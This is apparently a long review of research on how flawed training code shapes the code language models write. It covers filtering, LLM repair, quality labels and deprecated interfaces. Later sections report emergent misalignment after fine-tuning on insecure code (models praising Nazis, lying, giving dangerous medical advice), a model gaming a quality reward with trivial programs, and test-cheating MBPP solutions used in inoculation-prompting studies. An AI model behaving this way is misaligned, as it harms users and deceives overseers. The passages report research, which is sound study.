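The filters described so far were meant to raise test scores, but a program can pass every test and still leave files open or call a function that the library's developers plan to remove. Fine-tuning on translated Python made a model solve more Racket problems but write slightly worse Racket. To find out whether such flaws come from a model's training data, researchers can remove or repair the functions that contain them, train the model again, and look at what it writes. They usually find these functions with a static checker, a program that examines code without running it and flags patterns that reviewers regard as mistakes or poor practice.

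### An experiment with 4.4 million Python functions

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, extracted functions with descriptions from about 24 million Python files in The Stack. After discarding tests, placeholders, very long functions and functions with very short descriptions, they kept 4,413,130 functions for training and 551,641 for the final test.

Semgrep, a static checker run with 686 Python rules, flagged 219,723 of the training functions (4.98%). Another 37,253 (0.84%) were not valid Python. About half of the flaws were breaches of good practice, such as opening a file without naming its text encoding or making a web request with no time limit. About a fifth of the flagged functions had security weaknesses, such as database queries that an attacker could tamper with.

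The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model that had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. They trained one copy on all the functions and the other on the 4,156,154 that remained after they removed the flagged and invalid ones. Each copy made one pass over its data and then wrote a function for each of the 551,641 test descriptions. The table gives the results in percent.

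| Measure | Before fine-tuning | All functions | Cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that Semgrep flagged | 7.09 | 5.85 | 2.16 |
| Output that was not valid Python | 15.45 | 7.13 | 6.68 |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 39 | 51 | 50 |

Removing 6% of the training functions cut the share of flawed output by almost two-thirds. It had no measurable effect on correctness, since a difference of one percentage point on HumanEval is only one or two problems.

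Improta and colleagues also report that the odds of a flawed function were six times higher without the cleaning. That figure is easy to misread because it counts only the descriptions for which exactly one copy wrote a flawed function. Their percentages imply about 24,000 descriptions for which only the uncleaned copy's function was flawed, 3,800 for which only the cleaned copy's was, and 8,100 for which both were.

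The cleaned set contained nothing that Semgrep had flagged, so the remaining flaws must come from pretraining or from the model's own mistakes. The published shares imply that cleaning reduced breaches of good practice by about 75% but security flaws by only about 45%, from roughly 5,000 to 2,800.

Removing a function also removes anything else the model could have learned from it. If most functions that open a file omit the encoding, the filter discards most of the examples of opening files. That loss would hardly affect HumanEval scores, because the benchmark's problems are mostly small puzzles. In the larger test, both copies reproduced the original function exactly in 11% of cases, which is somewhat reassuring.

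### Repairing functions instead of removing them

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, avoided this loss by repairing functions. They used about 450,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a dataset often used to train coding models. Another checker, SonarQube, found 203,180 code smells (patterns that work but that reviewers regard as poor practice) in these functions. Two-thirds were names that broke Python's conventions. The next largest group, 33,926 cases, was code made hard to follow by deep nesting or many conditions.

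The researchers had DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a later model from the same family, repair each smell using step-by-step instructions for its type. This removed 91.6% of the smells, leaving 17,075. To check whether the repairs broke anything, they repeated the process on 50 projects with working tests. The code still passed after 91.3% of the repairs. Deleting commented-out code never caused a failure, but only 72.4% of the repairs to long parameter lists passed.

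If repairs failed at the same rate across the whole dataset, about 17,700 of them changed what the code does, which is about the number of smells that remained. Some repairs could also break code in other files. One of the paper's examples of a successful repair renames a function from `Eq` to `equality`, which is clearer but breaks any code that still calls `Eq`.

Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and on the repaired ones. They counted the smells in 1,000 functions that each model wrote. They also took 1,000 functions from the tested projects, hid one line in each, and measured how often the model's replacement passed the tests.

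| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | Smells, original data | Smells, repaired data | Pass@1 before (%) | Pass@1, original data (%) | Pass@1, repaired data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 152 | 159 | 62 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16 billion | 137 | 167 | 34 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 126 | 154 | 26 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 88.3 |

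Training on the original functions made all three models slightly worse on both measures, and training on the repaired ones made them better. Better names account for much of the reduction in smells, including 108 of the 133 that disappeared in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

Unlike removal, repair improved correctness, but the two studies used different data, checkers and tests, so they don't show that repair is the better method. The gain may also have come from the model that made the repairs, as with SwallowCode, where a strong model rewrote every file. Separating the effects would require training one model on a dataset with the smelly functions removed and another on the same dataset with them repaired.

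Reducing one kind of fault can make something else worse. He et al. describe an experiment in which fine-tuning made two open models less likely to import packages that don't exist, but also lowered their HumanEval scores. They also report that a hand-curated set of security fixes beat an uncurated set about 19 times as large, on both security and correctness. This result clearly favors quality over size, though on a narrow task.

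Few researchers have studied whether poor coding practice in training data leads to poor practice in generated code. He and colleagues counted 101 reported links between faults in training data and faults in generated code. Of these, 61 concern correctness, and only one connects poor maintainability (code that is hard to change later) in training data with poor maintainability in generated code. The count of one is slightly low, because they cite the Semgrep experiment only for its effect on invalid code, although it also measured maintainability.

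### Smells in human code and in model code

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, gave four models from 2021 to 2023 the same 1,000 Java tasks and compared the results with solutions from textbooks and highly rated Stack Overflow answers. The models' code had 63% more smells on average. The models mostly wrote smellier code on the same topics as people did, such as inheritance. Across 25 topics, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the model.

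We would expect this if models copy people's habits, but a simpler explanation is that some topics need longer solutions. A solution that uses inheritance needs several classes, while a basic exercise may need only a few lines, so the inheritance solution has more places for a smell, whoever writes it. This explanation is more likely because Paul and colleagues counted smells per solution, not per line. Their numbers are also not quite consistent, since the human solutions average 19.4 smells overall but no more than 6.9 in any single topic. The ranking of topics is therefore more useful than the counts.

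A translation experiment by Feischl and Kern, which Paul and colleagues summarise, offers a better clue. When models translated programs from one language to another, they did not carry over the smells in the original. The translations instead had smells that the models seemed to have learned in training for the new language. If so, the training data influenced the style more than the program being translated did.

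### Why the commonest solution wins

If several versions of a line would work, a model trained to predict the next token favours the most common one, whether or not it is the best.

Suppose that 70% of the functions that read a file omit the encoding and 30% name it (the figures are invented). A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will omit the encoding 70% of the time if it samples at its learned probabilities. But developers often run models at a lower "temperature", a setting that makes likely choices even likelier by raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of omitting the encoding becomes

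0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

If the model always picks the most likely option, it omits the encoding every time. A practice that is merely more common in the corpus can therefore become almost universal in the output. Adding more code with the same proportions doesn't help, because the model has already learned them.

Removing 6% of the functions may have had such a large effect in the Semgrep experiment because flawed code can be rare in the corpus as a whole but still be the usual way of doing one particular job. Once the filter removes those functions, most of the remaining code for that job uses the better way.

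### Python, NumPy and Flask

The same pull affects which language and libraries a model chooses. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to solve programming tasks without naming a language. The models used Python for 90% to 97% of the tasks. The researchers then asked for the first version of five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that needs very fast responses. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust.

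When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the model's most-used language in only 7 of the 40 cases. So a programmer may get a better choice by asking which language suits the job before asking for the code.

Libraries followed a similar pattern. On Python tasks, the models used NumPy, a popular numerical library, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. They used pandas, the established library for tabular data, in 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer and fast-growing alternative. For a web server, 88% of their answers used Flask and 9% used FastAPI. The prompts for the separate tasks told the models to use some outside library, which would have encouraged overuse, but the preferences were similar when the researchers relaxed that instruction.

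The amount of public code can't fully explain the models' preference for Python, since GitHub has far more Java files. Twist and colleagues suspect that developers include extra Python in their corpora or encourage its use in later training. The open models ran at lower default temperatures than the commercial ones and also varied their choice of libraries less, which fits the arithmetic above.

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports measurements showing that models also write more reliable code with popular frameworks. It predicts a feedback loop in which programmers move to the frameworks that assistants handle well and publish more code that uses them, giving the next models even more of that code to train on.

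The effect is probably weaker in established projects, which have already chosen their libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked at changes that coding agents proposed to real projects. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of these changes but added a new one to the project in only 1.3%. New projects don't have that constraint, and more recent work still finds a preference for popular libraries. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which models tended to overlook less popular libraries that would have done the same job.

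### Interfaces that have gone out of date

A deprecated interface is one that a library's developers have replaced and usually intend to remove. For instance, the machine learning library PyTorch replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021, but plenty of older public code still uses `torch.lstsq`.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 cases in which one of eight Python libraries had replaced an old interface with a new one. They found 9,022 public functions that used an old interface and 19,103 that used its replacement. They cut each function off just before the call to the interface and had seven models, the largest of them GPT-3.5, write the next line. Most of the lines used neither interface. Among those that used either, 25% to 38% used the old one.

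This is close to the old interfaces' 32% share of the public functions, but the match is less impressive than it looks because about a third of the prompts came from functions that had used the old interface, and the models mostly followed the code around the gap. They used the old interface 70% to 90% of the time when that code came from an outdated function, compared with 9% to 18% when it came from an updated one. A programmer maintaining an old project is therefore likely to get old calls, whatever the overall mix of old and new interfaces in the corpus.

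Frequency also did not predict the results for individual libraries. In scikit-learn, 45% of the functions used an old interface, but the models used it only around 20% of the time or less. In PyTorch, the share of old functions was slightly smaller (42%), yet the models used the old interface 50% to 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues think the models had the most trouble telling the old and new interfaces apart when the new one had a different location but worked the same way.

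*LibEvoBench* (2026) offers better evidence that the amount of code matters. It tests models on 29 library versions and compares interfaces that changed with ones that stayed the same. Scores on the unchanged interfaces were flat. On the changed ones, scores fell by 4.8 points from older to newer releases that came out before the models' training data ended, and by another 8.3 points for releases after that date. The paper attributes the decline to newer versions having less code written for them by the time of training. A larger amount of recent code would therefore probably help models use new interfaces.

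Ordinary tests often miss this problem, because a deprecated interface may keep working for years. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs that models had updated for a newer version of a library. With the best method, 80.49% passed when old interfaces that still ran were allowed, but only 50.00% passed when the programs had to use current ones.

Developers don't need a new corpus to try to correct a model's habit of writing outdated calls. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that replacing an old call after the model has written it leaves the outdated pattern in the model. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to use the replacement instead of the old interface. The method reduced outdated calls without harming general coding ability.

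### What a static checker misses

Most of the evidence on poor practice comes from static checkers, so it depends on how their rules define quality. Semgrep flagged about 5% of the functions in The Stack sample. In an earlier study that Improta and colleagues cite, Pylint flagged between 39% and 97% of the functions in three other datasets, mostly for bad indentation and long lines. Improta and colleagues automatically reformatted all their functions, so those warnings could not arise. They also deleted the comments inside the functions, so their experiment can't show whether well-commented training code produces well-commented output.

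Of the 686 Semgrep rules, 582 concern security and only 16 concern maintainability. A checker can also miss flaws of the kind it is designed to find. One detector of insecure code, cited by He and colleagues, was right about 96% of what it flagged but found only 79% of the cases it was meant to catch.

Many of the flaws in the fine-tuned model's output were calls with missing parentheses, such as `self.is_ready` where `self.is_ready()` was presumably meant. If `is_ready` is a stored value and not a method, however, the version without parentheses is correct. Two of the researchers checked 400 flagged cases by hand and accepted 97.75% of them, but whether this pattern is a flaw may depend on code outside the function, in another part of the project.

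In another example, the model trained on all the functions used MD5, an old hash function, to turn vehicle listing numbers into a column of codes. The model trained on the cleaned set used SHA-256, which is more secure. SHA-256 is a good default, but MD5 is harmless if the codes are only labels, and switching would break any match with codes already stored in a database.

A checker can also count a problem as fixed when a human reviewer would not. The repairs in *Clean Code, Better Models* removed 93.1% of the cases of overly complex code according to SonarQube, but two of the researchers inspected a sample by hand and judged that only 61.3% were gone. SonarQube was sometimes out of date, since it flagged functions that use `return` and `yield` together, which Python has allowed since version 3.3.

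Both experiments used the same checker to clean the data and to grade the output, so they measure how well a model learned that checker's rules. This is a bigger problem when developers use a checker's results as a training reward. He and colleagues describe a model that was rewarded only for quality and earned the reward by writing trivial programs that did nothing useful. Requiring the programs to pass tests as well reduced the problem.

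Design is the largest gap, because a dataset of separate functions doesn't show whether a project divides its work sensibly among its files. He and colleagues found no method that fully detects poor architecture across a whole repository. Paul and colleagues did check the design of classes, where the models' code had 21% more smells than the human solutions, compared with 73% more for line-by-line faults. But the tasks were short exercises that required little design.

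## Labelling poor code instead of removing it

Removing poor code also discards what is useful in it, and repairing it can break programs. A developer can avoid both problems by leaving the code unchanged and labelling it as good or poor. The model then trains on the whole corpus, and the developer asks it only for the kind of code labelled good.

In ordinary training, a model learns how common each way of writing a line is across the whole corpus. With markers, it learns separate proportions for code marked good and code marked bad. Suppose again that 70% of the functions that open a file omit the encoding, and that a checker marks exactly those functions as bad. The model learns to expect the encoding after a good marker but not after a bad one. If every request begins with the good marker, the model should name the encoding almost every time, even though most of the file-opening functions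 in the corpus omit it.

### A marker in front of every line

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) called this method conditional training and tested it on three tasks: writing prose without offensive text, writing prose without personal information, and writing Python that follows PEP 8, the language's official style guide.

For the Python task, they trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, on 1.5 million GitHub files (3.3 billion tokens). A checker counted the PEP 8 violations in each line. They put a good marker on lines with no violations and a bad marker on the rest, but left about 1% of lines unmarked so that the model would not depend entirely on markers. When the trained model wrote code, they prompted it with the good marker and blocked it from producing the bad one.

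Conditional training was compared with filtering, which dropped whole files with too many violations and repeated the remaining files until the model had read the same number of tokens. On the prose tasks, conditional training gave the best balance between good behaviour and general ability. In Python, it reduced violations, but less than filtering did.

The two measures of ability in Python ranked the methods differently. Filtering did worse than any other method when measured by how far each model's predictions were from those of Codex. On HumanEval, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training, and only at pass@100, while conditional training scored below ordinary training.

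HumanEval is closer to what a programmer wants than similarity to Codex, because Codex learned from ordinary GitHub code, and a model that avoids untidy lines will differ from it even if it is just as capable. But the HumanEval comparison was probably unfair to conditional training. In training, the model saw a marker before nearly every line. In the test, Korbak and colleagues supplied one good marker at the start and blocked all others, so the model had to write whole functions in a format that was rare in its training data.

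PEP 8 is also more convenient than realistic as a test of labelling. A formatting program can correct most violations automatically, as Improta and colleagues did with their functions, so a developer would hardly need markers for them.

A marker for good code may also have limited effect on a model working in an untidy file. Korbak and colleagues had another model write code snippets designed to provoke violations, and scores worsened over ten rounds for every training method. Part of the worsening in Python came from the snippets, which became messier and were scored together with the completions. Still, the result fits the experiments on outdated interfaces, in which models mostly followed the surrounding code.

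### Repository names, filenames and stars

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, used markers in a much larger model. They put the repository's name, the filename and the number of GitHub stars in front of code files, with the star counts grouped into five bands from zero to more than a thousand. They included each of the three independently with a probability of 20%, so about half of the files (0.8³, or 51%) had none and the model could also work without them. In principle, a user could then request a function as if it came from a popular project.

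Nobody appears to have published a comparison with a copy of StarCoder trained without the markers, so we don't know whether they helped. Stars are also a doubtful label, because BigCode's own star filter had worked so badly. For StarCoder 2, Lozhkov and colleagues dropped the star counts but kept repository names and file paths, including them half of the time.

### Grades in front of whole files

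The best evidence that quality labels help with code comes from Nvidia. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to grade documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. They turned the overall grade into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put the label in front of the document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on about 106 billion tokens of mixed text and code solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with these labels and 32.8% without them.

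In another experiment, they took a partly trained model and continued training it on SwallowCode, the corpus of rewritten Python. The table shows the scores for each label used in the prompt. The first row is for a model trained on the same files without labels. The MBPP prompts included the first line of each function.

| Training and prompt | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 35.6 | 49.6 |
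| Trained with labels, none in the prompt | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| "Low" in the prompt | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| "Medium-low" | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| "Medium" | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| "Medium-high" | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| "High" | 36.0 | 50.3 |

A label in the prompt usually helped, but the "high" label was barely better than ordinary training. Only about 3.5% of SwallowCode had the top grade, and Cui and colleagues describe those files as narrow in style. With the "high" label, the model wrote longer programs, averaging 1,474 characters on MBPP compared with 915 for "medium-low". It also imported outside libraries that the test machine did not have. Longer programs and outside libraries might suit a real project, but the tests don't measure whether a reviewer would have preferred the code.

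The labels also led models to rename functions, a side effect SwallowCode's developers had already seen. In a related run, a model given the "high" label renamed `find_Volume` to `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`, and 58% of its MBPP programs had the wrong function name, compared with 4% without a label. Cui and colleagues therefore added the function's first line to the prompt.

The grader had judged general text quality, not whether code was correct or well divided into functions, so a "high" label elicited whatever qualities the grader had scored highly. Cui and colleagues also chose the best label by its score on the benchmark. They gave the ordinary model the same choice of prompts, so the comparison is fair, but a developer would need a separate set of problems to choose a label.

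Cui and colleagues compared labelling with filtering, but only on mathematical text. They trained models on labelled text from the top grade, the top two grades or the top three. Models did better when trained on more grades, and the model trained on the top grade alone eventually got worse as training repeated the same small set of text. This agrees with *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which found that pretraining was surprisingly resilient to low-quality data. Both results suggest that strict filtering discards useful material, but neither comes from code.

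Other work on pretraining is less consistent. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained with detailed quality scores or web addresses in front of its documents learned as much from 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did from 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. The result for coarse labels is hard to reconcile with the gains from Nvidia's five labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that labels can make a model worse at working out from a short passage what sort of text it is continuing. A coding assistant constantly needs this ability to pick up a project's conventions from a few lines.

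Users also don't type labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) deals with this by leaving the labels off for the last 10% of training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) instead inserts a warning marker inside harmful passages. When the model writes, the software steers it away from continuations that would probably lead to the marker, so the user doesn't have to type anything extra. The same method could work for insecure code, but it would need a reliable way to detect that code.

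### The same insecure code with a different request

The request before a piece of code can also act as a label and change what a model learns from the same code. In the best-known example, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security weakness and did not mention it.

The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to eight test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The 20% figure is probably too high. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Betley and colleagues picked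 those eight questions after seeing results, and the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%.

Two control datasets help to explain the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model misbehave on the standard questions. Since the second control used the same code as the original dataset, the requests must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for a class explains the insecure answer without implying that whoever wrote it meant harm.

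The class request did not remove the problem entirely. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, which gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the class requests, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

The researchers also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to a real corpus. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when it was told to put its answers in a Python string. Diluting the poor examples with good ones had mostly taught the model to limit its bad behaviour to certain contexts.

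Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. OpenAI found it again with newly generated insecure code, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that bad advice on subjects such as health and law also caused it. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. On average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint saved before the misalignment appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. Among eight open models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), susceptibility varied greatly and was lowest in the two newest.

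The code in these datasets has hidden security weaknesses, which resemble sabotage more than carelessness. None of the experiments tested untidy or outdated code, so they give no reason to think that training on code that omits a file encoding would make a model malicious.

### Naming the fault during training

Two papers from 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this observation into a training method. The developer adds an explicit request for the flaw to each flawed example, and leaves the request out when people use the model. If the request already accounts for the bad answer, training should change the model's usual behaviour less.

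Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the conversation) that read "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that prompt, the model showed very little of the broad misalignment, but it still wrote insecure code. The method is therefore not much help to someone who wants better code.

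In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2 7B on MBPP solutions that cheat by returning the expected answer to one visible test. They added an instruction to each training request, telling the model to write code that works only on that test. This instruction took the place of the bad marker in conditional training. The resulting model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also beat the original model, even though every solution it was trained on cheated. It presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow requests from the bad solutions.

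The instruction's wording matters. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that, before training, most reliably makes the model misbehave, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often failed to produce the fault, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests.

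Later attempts to repeat the results had mixed success. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes rerunning seven experiments with weaker models and a single training run per condition. On insecure code, only one of two inoculation prompts reduced the broad misalignment. An unrelated prompt also reduced it, and varying the wording of the inoculation prompt between examples removed the benefit. A model trained with one fixed prompt may tie everything it learns, wanted or not, to that prompt and show less of it when the prompt is missing. In several experiments, the prompt also suppressed the wanted behaviour.

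Misalignment can also come back. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, inoculated against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that asked it to be truth-seeking, while the original model did not.

Researchers have since tried more precise labels. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) put the instruction only on examples that contained the unwanted behaviour and gave clean examples a neutral prompt. On average, this preserved more of the wanted behaviour and led to less of the unwanted behaviour than putting the instruction on every example. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaced the instruction with a newly trained label that users can't easily reproduce by typing. Qwen and OLMo models trained this way cheated on MBPP tests far less often than those trained with an ordinary instruction, but a typed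 description of the cheating brought it back in two of the three models tested.

### Choosing between removal, repair and labelling

Nobody has compared the three methods on the same flawed code. The table sets out how they differ.

| Method | Needs | Keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A judge of which code is poor | Only the code that passes | Losing useful code, especially in scarce languages |
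| Repair | A judge, a model that writes the language well, and tests | Every file, in altered form | Breaking programs or making them too alike |
| Labelling | A judge, and a way to supply the label in use | Every file, unchanged | The model can still write the poor code |

Removal, repair and labelling all depend on the checker, but its mistakes do different amounts of harm. If it wrongly flags a good function, removal loses the function and repair may break it. With labelling, the function gets the wrong label, but the model still learns from it. Developers can also change which label they ask for after training. When "high" turned out to be a poor choice for code, Cui and colleagues could ask for "medium-low" instead. If they had deleted the lower grades, they would have had to train again.

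For Python, removal is a strong choice when flaws are few and a checker can find them. It worked well in the Semgrep experiment, and the only direct comparison of labels with filtering on code style favoured filtering. For OCaml, labelling may be the better choice, because deleted files are hard to replace and a model that writes OCaml badly can't be trusted to repair flawed ones. Labelling only requires judging each file, which a compiler or style checker can often do. It is therefore the natural method to try for scarce languages, though none of these experiments tested it on one.

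Whether to label or remove poor code also depends on the type of flaw. A formatter can easily fix bad spacing, so there is no reason to delete or label code that has it. The case for removal is stronger for deliberately hidden security weaknesses, because a model trained on labelled examples can still write them, and the inoculation experiments show how easily an unexpected prompt can bring such behaviour back. However, a model trained without insecure code might be worse at spotting it when reviewing other people's code, and none of these studies measured that.
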